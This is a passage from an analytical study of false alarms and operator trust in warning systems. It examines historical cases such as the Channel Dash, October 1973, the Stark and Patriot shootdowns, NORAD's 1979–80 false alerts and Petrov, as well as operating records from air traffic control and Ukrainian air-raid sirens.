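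German planning papers fit badly with all of these. In a message of 5 February, quoted in the online study *Unternehmen Cerberus*, the naval command in the west told the Luftwaffe that the British undoubtedly recognised any jamming immediately. It therefore wanted the jamming to begin abruptly when the ships were off Fécamp, on the Normandy coast, unless the British had already spotted them. The next day, the Luftwaffe agreed to this for the Strait of Dover. The planners would have had less reason to delay the jamming if they believed they had spent weeks lulling the operators.

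British records also suggest that the jamming began suddenly. R. V. Jones, the RAF's head of scientific intelligence, wrote in July 1942 that it was the first jamming to be both sustained and powerful. Martini may still have run a programme of his own that the navy's papers do not mention. The earlier jamming could also have dulled the operators' attention unintentionally. The operators' reaction is well documented, but it is uncertain whether it resulted from deliberate conditioning.

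The reaction mattered less than the popular story implies. The ships had been at sea for more than ten hours before the jamming started. Radar faults had disrupted two of the three British air patrols that should have found them in the night. The British high command had not become complacent either. On 2 February the Admiralty predicted that the ships would come up the Channel with about twenty fighters constantly overhead.

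Byford thinks that if the British bombers had attacked an hour earlier, some might have found *Scharnhorst* lying stationary after she hit a mine at 14.31. They were late partly because Bomber Command had kept 300 aircraft ready for only a few days before its acting commander released 200 of them and put the rest on four hours' notice. He did this because he thought waiting for the attack kept his aircraft from the more useful work of bombing Germany, not because he had stopped believing a warning. An adversary can produce the same result merely by delaying.

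### The Mosquitoes over Berlin

On the night of 17 August 1943, the RAF sent 597 bombers to destroy the German rocket research centre at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. Eight Mosquitoes, fast light bombers, flew to Berlin instead. Mosquitoes had been bombing Berlin along the same route for some time, repeatedly sending people in the towns below to their shelters. According to the U.S. Army, the Germans mistook the eight for the first planes of another raid on the capital and sent 203 fighters there. The RAF lost 40 of the bombers sent to Peenemünde. The Army cites a postwar German account that the ruse saved as many as 160 bombers.

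Earlier raids had taught the German defenders to expect such a flight to go to Berlin, so they responded in force but in the wrong place. When some of the fighter pilots saw fires to the north, they turned back towards Peenemünde, and the last wave of bombers suffered most of the losses. The Army presents this as a case of conditioning, alongside the Channel Dash, but the Germans did not ignore the alarm, and the earlier alarms were not false, since bombs fell on Berlin.

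The RAF planned that night's diversion, but whether any of the earlier raids were flown to prepare for it is uncertain, because harassing Berlin was reason enough to fly them. The danger for a warning system is a confident but wrong identification. A detector trained to associate a certain route and speed with a raid on the capital could make the same mistake, and its operators would have no false alarms to make them doubt it.

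### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of 6 October 1973. Egypt had assembled its forces at the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise that began on 1 October. Its chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, later wrote that the army had called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times that year. Two days before the attack, it released thousands of them, as armies do when an exercise is ending. Egypt planned this conditioning, which is among the best documented examples because the planners themselves described it.

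In the spring, reports that Egypt would attack in May led the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, to order a higher alert and some mobilisation, at a cost usually put at ten million dollars or more. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely, and Egypt did not attack. In the autumn Zeira again judged war unlikely, and Israel did not begin a general mobilisation of its reserves until the morning of the attack.

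It is uncertain whether Egypt caused the spring alarm deliberately. President Anwar Sadat claimed in his memoirs that he had. He also said that Moshe Dayan, the Israeli defence minister, was asked why he had not mobilised in October and answered that Sadat had made him do it twice before, at a cost of ten million dollars each time. The story flatters Sadat, which is a reason to doubt it. Other evidence suggests that he seriously considered attacking in May and postponed it, in which case the alarm was a by-product, like those of 1939–40.

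How much the spring alarm mattered is also open to dispute. The Israeli commission of inquiry under the judge Shimon Agranat put most weight on a fixed belief within military intelligence, known as "the concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli air bases, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Zeira held this belief before the alarm, so the alarm cannot have created it, though the alarm may well have protected it. He had been right that there would be no war when others were worried, so his next estimate carried more weight.

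A government chooses among advisers, and a false alarm raises the standing of whoever dismissed it. An adversary who induces one may therefore strengthen the sceptics on the other side even if no individual changes his mind. No laboratory experiment on the cry-wolf effect has included this mechanism, since the students in those studies judged a machine alone.

Mobilising in response to a false alarm also does more harm than answering one in the experiments. Israel's reservists were a large part of its workforce, so calling them up halted much of the economy. Under the ideal operator's rule, this meant that leaders needed a high probability of war before they would mobilise. They did take less disruptive measures, and the regular army was on its highest alert the day before the attack.

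### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

In all of these cases, people decided what counted as an alarm. Igloo White was one of the first large systems in which computers took on part of that work. The United States operated it from late 1967 to early 1973 against North Vietnamese supply routes in Laos. Aircraft dropped thousands of microphones and ground-vibration sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. The sensors radioed their signals to aircraft overhead, which relayed them to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Analysts there used IBM computers to look for convoys and passed on targets for bombing.

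The historian Paul Edwards wrote in *The Closed World* (1996) that the North Vietnamese learned to fool the system with bags of urine and tape recordings of trucks, so that American aircraft bombed empty jungle. If he is right, the North Vietnamese deliberately caused false alarms on a large scale, though the alarms were for supply trucks and not an attack.

Small successes are plausible, but a claim that deception regularly misdirected the bombing would need better evidence, preferably from the Vietnamese side. Urine could set off a chemical detector that reacts to ammonia, and American helicopters carried such "people sniffers", mainly over South Vietnam. It would have no effect on a microphone or a vibration sensor. A tape recording could fool a microphone, but analysts looked for sensors that responded one after another at the speed of a moving truck, so anyone imitating a convoy would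 have needed several recorders along the road, started in the right order.

Critics often mention that the US Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks in a year than American diplomats believed North Vietnam had. The counting was clearly badly wrong, but aircrews could have caused the excess by overestimating their hits, without any spoofing.

The Americans continued bombing for years, so whatever false alarms the North Vietnamese caused did not discredit the sensors. Any false alarms helped the North Vietnamese because the Americans kept believing them and dropped bombs on tape recorders instead of trucks.

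### Syria fires at nothing

Early on 17 April 2018, Syrian air defences launched several missiles, and state media reported an attack on the Shayrat air base near Homs. Later that day, the official account was that there had been no attack and that a false alarm had set off the sirens and the missiles. An unnamed commander in the alliance supporting the Syrian government, quoted by Reuters, blamed the false alarm on a joint Israeli and American electronic attack on Syria's radars. The Pentagon said it had not been active in the area.

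The commander's explanation is technically possible, because a transmitter can put false echoes on a radar screen. But nobody published radar recordings or any other evidence, and he had a motive to blame an enemy, since an attack is less embarrassing than a mistake by one's own side. A simpler explanation is that the crews were expecting another strike, because American, British and French missiles had hit Syria three days earlier, and may have fired at a flock of birds or at false echoes from faulty equipment. The case is too uncertain to cite as a known induced false alarm.

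Even if the commander was right, the crews at first believed the alarm too readily, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. There is also no sign that the embarrassment made them hesitant afterwards. Five months later, during an Israeli air raid, Syrian missiles shot down a Russian reconnaissance aircraft by mistake. An electronic attack like the one the commander described might still have helped the attackers by revealing where the launchers were.

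### Decoys and feints in Ukraine

Russia has used false targets against Ukraine in far greater numbers. Since 2024 it has sent cheap drones without a significant warhead alongside armed Shahed-type drones. In November 2024 the Associated Press reported that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones aimed at Ukraine. Some carry a reflector that makes them look larger on radar. Russia sends the decoys deliberately, mainly to exhaust the defence by drawing fire and using up missiles and the crews' time.

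Exhausting a defence and discrediting its warnings are different aims that partly conflict. A decoy uses up a missile only if the defenders believe it may be armed. Once they stop believing this and stop firing at them, the decoys no longer use up missiles, but the armed drones among them get through.

On these figures, Ukraine appears to be far from the point where ignoring the alarms would make sense. If half the drones are armed, half the alarms are true, and answering one is worthwhile whenever a hit would do more harm than a wasted shot. In the earlier worked example, ignoring alarms made sense only if fewer than 6.25% were true. Ukraine's problem is the price and supply of interceptors. It now also uses truck-mounted machine guns and small interceptor drones, which make a wasted shot much cheaper.

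Ukraine has often sounded sirens across the country when a Russian MiG-31K takes off, because the aircraft can carry a Kinzhal ballistic missile that reaches its target within minutes. Most of these flights end without a launch. Ukrainian officials have accused Russia of using them to wear people down, but pilots also need to train, so the purpose of any single flight is uncertain. Civilians have responded less to sirens as the war has gone on. This does not show that radar crews also respond less, since they must track the aircraft whether or not civilians take shelter.

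Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine followed a false alarm. In the spring of 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine and then announced that they were going home. When forces gathered again that winter, several European governments, and for a long time Ukraine's own leaders, doubted American warnings of a full invasion. In mid-February 2022 newspapers named the 16th as the likely date, but the attack did not come until the 24th. It is unknown whether Moscow intended the spring build-up to condition observers to dismiss a later one. The doubters were also sceptical because an invasion looked like a terrible idea for Russia. American officials relied partly on preparations that an exercise does not require, such as moving blood supplies towards the border.

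### Ignored signs before 7 October 2023

Israel watched the border with Gaza through a dense network of cameras, radars and underground sensors, backed by intercepted communications. Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 was still an almost complete surprise, despite many warning signs. *The New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a more senior officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Young soldiers who monitored the cameras said they had also reported Hamas training near the fence, and that their superiors had not taken it seriously.

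Repetition may have contributed to the surprise. Hamas had held large exercises since December 2020, including mock raids on Israeli positions, and published videos of them. Crowds rioted at the fence in September 2023. On the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed Hamas members activating Israeli SIM cards, but the group had done this before without attacking. Officers discussed the signs and decided to wait for more information.

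The fighters needed to train in any case, so the exercises were at least partly real training. Hamas may also have meant them to dull Israel's attention, but this is uncertain. Israeli inquiries have mostly blamed a belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet, a belief similar to "the concept" of 1973. It would have led officers to discount the signs even if they had never seen them before.

Experiments examine doubt among operators, but here the soldiers at the screens were often worried. The disbelief arose higher up, among people who received a summary and fitted it to a theory they already held. A better detector on the fence would not have changed that theory. In the first minutes of the attack, Hamas drones also dropped explosives on cameras and remote-controlled guns. Hamas was by then disabling the automated system, so the system's credibility no longer mattered.

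### Exercises around Taiwan

China's flights and exercises near Taiwan may be doing both at once. By October 2020 Taiwan's air force had sent up fighters nearly 3,000 times that year to meet Chinese aircraft, at a cost of about 900 million US dollars. In March 2021 a deputy defence minister told parliament that the air force no longer sent fighters every time, and often tracked the aircraft with ground-based missile radars instead. The flights kept increasing, and more than 3,000 Chinese aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone in 2024. China has also repeatedly held large exercises surrounding the island since August 2022, some with hardly any notice.

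Taiwan's decision in 2021 shows how exhaustion can reduce the response to an alarm without reducing belief in it. The air force still regarded Chinese aircraft as a possible threat, but it lacked the resources to meet them all, so it chose a less demanding response that kept them under watch. If an attack began as one of these flights, though, fewer fighters would already be in the air.

It is uncertain whether China means to condition Taiwan, because other purposes would also explain the activity. Its crews gain experience, and each exercise is a political signal, often sent after a speech or visit that Beijing dislikes. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said in February 2025 that the exercises were rehearsals and were becoming large enough to hide preparations for a real attack.

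Taiwan has not yet been attacked, so it is unknown whether its defenders would distinguish an attack from another flight or exercise in time. Any software trained on the records of these years would also have no example of an attack to learn from, because every flight and exercise ended with the aircraft going home.

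## Incident investigations: operators who trusted too little and too much

Writers have blamed earlier false alarms for two naval disasters of the 1980s, the missile attacks on HMS Sheffield and USS Stark. The official findings support this only weakly. The evidence is firmer for the opposite error, in which a crew believes a false alarm and fires.

### HMS Sheffield

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine Super Étendard aircraft fired Exocet missiles at the British task force. One hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield, killing 20 of her crew. According to a naval history blog run by a business called Hampshire Prints, radar operators on the carrier HMS Invincible had detected the aircraft nineteen minutes earlier, but after a run of false alarms in the preceding days, the carrier's staff classified the contact as spurious and nobody alerted the fleet.

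A vendor's blog is weak evidence for this account, which would be a clear case of the cry-wolf effect if true. The board of inquiry's report became public in 2017, and the findings journalists have quoted from it are about other failings. Cobain (2017) reported in *The Guardian* that officers were "mesmerised" by the sight of the missiles and failed to raise the alarm. According to extracts on the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, the anti-air warfare officer was having coffee in the wardroom when the attack began, and some of the crew were "bored and a little frustrated by inactivity".

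The nearby destroyer HMS Glasgow spotted the aircraft and warned Sheffield. Sheffield's anti-air warfare officer hurried back to the operations room but did not believe his ship was within range of the Exocets, according to the military website Sandboxx. A radio transmission had blanked out the radar that might have shown him the aircraft.

The officer misjudged the missile's range, so he could have believed Glasgow's warning and still thought Sheffield was safe. Boredom also suggests that the watch had too few alarms rather than too many. None of this rules out a cry-wolf effect on Invincible, where different people were judging a different contact report. Confirming that effect would require a log of the carrier's earlier warnings and testimony from whoever dismissed this one. Even if the effect were confirmed, the earlier alarms might not have been deliberate.

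### USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake, and 37 sailors died. Iraq was at war with Iran and on fairly good terms with the United States. The crew of an American radar aircraft had told the ship about the Mirage an hour before the attack.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released a censored copy of his report. At about 21.03, a radar operator asked to send the Mirage a standard radio warning. The tactical action officer, who was then in charge of the ship's defence, answered "No, wait". Two minutes later the Mirage turned towards the ship, and nobody in the operations room noticed. The Mirage fired at 21.07 and again at 21.08, and the first missile hit at 21.09. The Stark never fired a weapon or launched a decoy.

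According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the sailor operating the SLQ-32, a receiver that recognises radars and missiles by their signals, had turned off the sound that announces an incoming missile. He later said that it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. This resembles the airline pilots in the simulator who switched off collision warnings after repeated false alerts. But the explanation comes from the operator himself, who had a motive to justify what he had done. Sharp's published findings neither confirm nor contradict him, because censors removed most of the passages about the ship's sensors.

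Silencing the alarm may have made no difference. The receiver also marks a missile with a symbol on the screen, which specialists consider very hard to mistake, and neither operator saw one. The U.S. Naval Institute suggests that the receiver's software may have been flawed or out of date. If the software failed to recognise the Exocet, the alarm would not have sounded even if it had been switched on. The sound would have mattered, however, if the symbol appeared while the operator was looking away, and a question from the tactical action officer may have briefly distracted him.

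The crew had become used to the aircraft itself. The Iraqi air force had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. Sharp found that the watch assumed the Mirage would fly past harmlessly, and that they began collecting data for the report they would have to file. Recent intelligence messages had warned of an indiscriminate attack, and the day before, the captain had attended a briefing on the Iraqi flights.

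The crew were right to think an attack unlikely. If the flights were alike, 330 without an attack on an American warship meant the crew could be 95% confident that the chance of one on the next flight was below about 0.9%. But their first available response was a radio call. Even at a 0.9% chance, calling is worthwhile if a missed attack is more than about 110 times as bad as an unnecessary call, and it was far worse than that. Three days earlier, another Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. Her crew radioed the pilot, turned the ship to bring her guns to bear, and readied a missile and decoys. The Mirage never turned towards her.

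Investigators and the captain disagreed about the cause. Sharp concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended her if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Captain Glenn Brindel, whom the Navy relieved of command, admitted deficiencies in the watch but blamed radars and electronics that "did not function as advertised", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. Brindel's explanation implies that the sensors missed the missiles, while Sharp's implies that the crew knew enough to act without any missile alarm. The silenced sound has little importance in either account.

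### Patriot crews in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In both cases the system had raised a false alarm and the operators did not reject it in time.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power with no warning to the aircrew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

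The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing causes found by the RAF's board of inquiry. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just Iraq's. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

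After this, commanders put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before launch. The second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18, happened despite this precaution. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led a study of the shootdowns, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. Interference between radars had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own radar and found the F/A-18 instead.

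Automation therefore shaped the two decisions differently. The Tornado's attackers chose to fire, but a computer had already classified the aircraft for them. In the second case, the director did not realise, or did not remember, that he was making the decision to fire.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and a mistaken launch would have been a minor concern in a nuclear war. Patriot operates in lower airspace, where there are many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, calculated that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. That is over 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile.

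Friendly sorties so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a tiny error rate mattered. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on about one sortie in 20,000, but these shootdowns made up two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%. The board noted that Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the error rate per observation was even lower. It considered the missile defence a substantial success, since eight of the nine engagements of real missiles certainly succeeded and the ninth probably did. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which did not come.

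The Army had taught Patriot crews to believe what their consoles showed, whereas trust in the complacency experiments came from long experience of a reliable system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that operational tests had repeatedly shown the system misclassifying aircraft and raising false alarms, but this information never reached the crews' training. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training for it consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

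Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the operators. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they had followed the rules. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, concluding that he had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that both crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

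An Army briefing after the shootdowns recommended operating Patriot manually and avoiding units that act on their own, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. But Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at targets Patriot was defending.

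These incidents should encourage an adversary more than the cry-wolf experiments do. Two false alarms, both believed, led commanders to disable a system that had engaged every missile it was supposed to stop, without a long run of false alarms to wear down its operators' trust. The interference behind the second alarm was accidental, and there is no evidence that Iraq could have produced it. But an enemy who can provoke one shootdown of a friendly aircraft may damage trust in a warning system more than one who causes a hundred alarms that crews correctly dismiss.

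### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

The duty officers who watched for a Soviet nuclear attack probably had the most practice at dismissing false alarms. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, collected data from satellites and radars. When something looked odd, officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference" by telephone to assess it. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". The last stage, a "missile attack conference", would include the President.

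Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated several false alerts and published their counts in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

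In the first half of 1980, the officers held about twelve display conferences a day. Some of the routine ones only followed changes to the sensors, so they were not strictly false alarms. All 147 conferences about possible threats ended without an attack. Hart and Goldwater explained that the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat.

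On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a mass missile attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that ten fighters took off from three bases and that officials took about six minutes to decide there was no attack. The tape's makers had designed it to look like an attack, so it was close to the perfect imitation considered earlier. Officers rejected the warning because the radar stations detected no missiles. They were also sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were calm enough to make an attack seem unlikely.

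The alarm of 3 June 1980 looked much less like a real attack. At 2.26 in the morning, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. A faulty chip was inserting the digit 2 at random into messages that should have contained only zeros. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

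The false alarm recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. Engineers had changed the software after the first alarm so that it would recognise a repeat, but it did not do so immediately (U.S. Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980), and the bomber crews started their engines again.

There is no sign that these crews were slower or less willing the second time, which they should have been if the cry-wolf effect worked on them as it did on students. The duty officer had orders to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, whether or not he doubted it. Starting engines was also a modest step that he could easily reverse. This is some evidence that a rule can keep doubt from affecting the first response, though we can infer little from two alarms in four days about what would happen after fifty.

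Strategic Air Command instead changed its rule because of the false alarms, telling duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's data with data arriving directly from the sensors. This was sensible after a fault in NORAD's communications equipment, but it added a step before the bombers could prepare to escape. The air force at Darwin reportedly tightened its identification rules in a similar way after a series of false alarms.

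Hart and Goldwater were impressed by how well the controllers had handled the false data, but noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards. They asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first, and left the question open. An attacker who could put obviously false data on the displays might need staff to distrust the system only for the first minutes of a real attack, while they looked for a fault. The main protection would be the direct feeds from the sensors, as long as somebody was still watching them.

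Marshal Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, said of the 1979 incident that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the "complacency" about handling them disturbed him. It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether an officer dismissed an alarm because he had checked it or out of habit. In June 1980 the officers could give specific reasons for dismissing the alarm, which suggests that they had checked.

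### Petrov's decision

Stanislav Petrov had much less information to judge by. He was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when the computer reported that an American missile had been launched. It then reported four more and rated the warning as highly reliable. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Ground radars, which could confirm a launch only minutes later, detected nothing.

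In interviews years later, he gave several reasons. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he thought the Soviet Union had rushed it into service. The operators who watched the satellite images could not see any missiles. He also admitted he had not been sure, and put the odds at about even.

The small number of missiles was good evidence that the alarm was false. Suppose, for illustration, that such a system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 nights, and that the chance of an American attack on a given night was one in 100,000. An alarm would then be true about 1% of the time. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with just five missiles, while false alarms usually look like that, the probability of a real attack falls to about 0.01%. Tension between the two countries was high that month, so Petrov may reasonably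 have started with a higher figure, but the five missiles should have lowered it by the same factor.

Petrov's choice is defensible even at the 50-50 odds he remembered. In most warning systems a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but with nuclear weapons the reverse can be true. Acting on a false alarm could start a war that would otherwise not have happened, while retaliating against a real attack would not stop the missiles already in flight. If starting a war by mistake is four times as bad as failing to retaliate in time, then under the operator's rule he should act only when the probability of an attack exceeds 80%. However, Petrov was deciding whether to report an attack, not whether to launch. His superiors could still have waited for the radars, so reporting an attack was less dangerous than popular accounts imply, and historians disagree about how close the world came to war.

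His distrust of the system came from knowing how engineers had built it, not from a long run of false alarms, so it was not a cry-wolf effect. It would have applied equally to a true alarm. The report of five missiles gave him a reason for disbelief beyond prejudice against new equipment. Given what he knew, he showed good judgment, helped by a distrust that turned out to be justified.

Petrov was on duty by chance. He had trained as an engineer, and he thought that colleagues with a purely military education would probably have reported an attack. An enemy could also have exploited his reasoning, because he would have taken an attack that began with a handful of missiles, perhaps aimed at the leadership in Moscow, for a malfunction. Most of what is known about his thinking comes from his own accounts, given after he knew he had been right.

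### Hindsight and missing cases

Inquiries follow disasters, so they give a distorted picture of how often operators are wrong. Suppose crews dismiss 1,000 alarms over several years. 998 are false, and the other two each lead to a sunken ship and a board of inquiry. The crews were right 99.8% of the time, but each board examines only a case in which a crew ignored a true warning. The boards have no record of the 998 false alarms and can't assess what would have happened if crews had believed them, so their findings alone don't show that crews should stop ignoring warnings.

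The same bias affects studies of excessive trust. An inquiry that looked only at the two Patriot shootdowns would have found that the system was wrong every time. The Defense Science Board's figures are more useful than a reconstruction of either accident because they also include the nine missile engagements and the 41,000 sorties. The figures still leave out any false tracks that Patriot crews noticed and rejected.

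The Coontz reacted promptly to an Iraqi Mirage, but this attracted attention only because the Stark failed to react three days later. NORAD spokesmen said its computers and communications equipment had been sending out false data two or three times a year. This was an estimate, because nobody kept records of such errors before June 1980, and the officers who had recognised them left no evidence of how they did it.

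Knowing the outcome also makes the right answer look more obvious than it was. In Sharp's report, the Mirage's turn towards the Stark at 21.05 stands out as the moment when somebody should have acted. His team took about two weeks to establish the sequence from testimony and radio recordings made on another ship, and had to shift some of the times by a minute to make them fit. The crew had four minutes between the turn and the first hit, and did not know that this turn mattered when all the earlier changes of course had not.

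Hawley's own warning needs similar caution. In 1992 he wrote a paper about the dangers of automated air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. His account of the causes also agrees with the Defense Science Board's. But critics have presumably also written warnings about systems that never failed, and people rarely go back to those. Hawley himself claims only that specialists can predict which kinds of error will occur, not when or how many.

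None of these inquiries found that an enemy had deliberately caused a false alarm. They dealt with worn chips, faulty transponders, clouds and a forgotten firing mode. Investigators looking for a broken part may stop once they find one. If an adversary had set off an alarm in a way that resembled an ordinary fault, investigators could easily have recorded it as one.

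## Operating records: warning systems in daily use

Records of warning systems in everyday use include the uneventful alarms that accident inquiries leave out. In the best-known study of such records, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for a cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers and did not find one. They analysed radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft may be about to come closer than the rules allow. 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres. The same team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers five centres and gives nearly the same figures.

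Wickens and colleagues found that air traffic controllers at the centres with the most false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but found no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true ones or that responses came later. If false alerts had made these controllers distrustful, they should have answered true alerts late or not at all. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. They watch the traffic themselves and can usually see a conflict developing, so they seldom have to decide whether to believe the system.

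When a conflict was hard to picture from the radar display, controllers relied on the system more but complied with its alerts less. This is a concern for air defence, because a crew watching for aircraft beyond the horizon has little to look at except what the system shows.

The result also fits the laboratory findings better than it first appears. Between 42% and 72% of alerts at these centres were true, and the participants tested by Getty and colleagues still responded quickly when only 39% of warnings were true. The Berlin students who could check their alarms mostly did so instead of ignoring them, and controllers can also check an alert by looking at the screen. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a crew would respond when nearly all its alarms are false.

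*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes how three controllers reviewed all 315 conflict alerts that one system in West Africa recorded between January and November 2023. Only two were true, so 99.4% were false (the paper misprints this as 99.9% and 99.99%). In 229 cases the system had mistaken one aircraft for two, because the aircraft's radar position did not match the position it broadcast. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft. Diack and colleagues attribute the other 55 false alerts to controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before the aircraft left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload.

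Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they analysed a false alert before acknowledging it. The other seven simply suppressed such alerts because there were so many. No incident followed, and Diack and colleagues think controllers stayed safe by anticipating conflicts with the help of other, more accurate alerts. But there were only two true alerts in eleven months, too few to show whether the seven would have responded to a real one.

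Aircraft broadcast their positions without authentication, so an adversary with a transmitter on the ground could in principle imitate the most common fault by creating a similar mismatch. Controllers who get about one such alert a day would have little reason to suspect interference.

Unanswered alerts are poor evidence of distrust by themselves. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers at American facilities did not respond to most safety alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for en-route traffic were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded. Such a method might hide a cry-wolf effect by counting a true alert as a nuisance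 when a controller ignored it out of disbelief.

### Air raid sirens in Ukraine

Controllers answer alerts as part of their job, whereas civilians have to interrupt their work or sleep. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, measured how people responded to 3,256 air raid alerts between March and September 2022. They used location data from about 17 million mobile devices, roughly 60% of those in Ukraine, and compared how far the devices moved each minute from ten minutes before an alert to thirty minutes after. Movement rose sharply after an alert as people hurried to safety, but the rise was much smaller from July to September than in earlier months.

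Van Dijcke and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline. Altitude data from the phones showed that people were also going underground less, which suggests they had not switched to nearby basements. The response fell just as much among people who were away from home or already travelling, so the decline is unlikely to be due to people staying indoors behind two walls, as official advice allowed. It also fell about equally in places above and below the median share of recent false alarms. If false alarms had destroyed trust, it should have fallen most where that share was high. In the later months, people responded less if their region had spent more time under alert in the previous three weeks. Van Dijcke and colleagues concluded that the main cause was fatigue.

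This is the best evidence that people can stop responding to warnings for reasons other than false alarms, but it doesn't rule out distrust as a cause. If, for example, 85% of alarms were false in half the places and 95% in the other half, residents might not have noticed the difference. A region with more hours under alert probably also had more false alarms in total, even if their share was no higher. Alerts also covered whole regions, so when a missile hit a town a hundred kilometres away, the researchers could count the alert as true, while a resident who saw and heard nothing might reasonably remember it as false.

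The decline probably led to more deaths. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the public's response to alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35% to 45% of the casualties that occurred, or about 26% to 31% of those that would have occurred without the response. If people had kept responding as they did at first, they might have avoided a further 8% to 15% of the casualties observed in the later months. The estimates assume that the link between movement and casualties in the early months held as the war changed.

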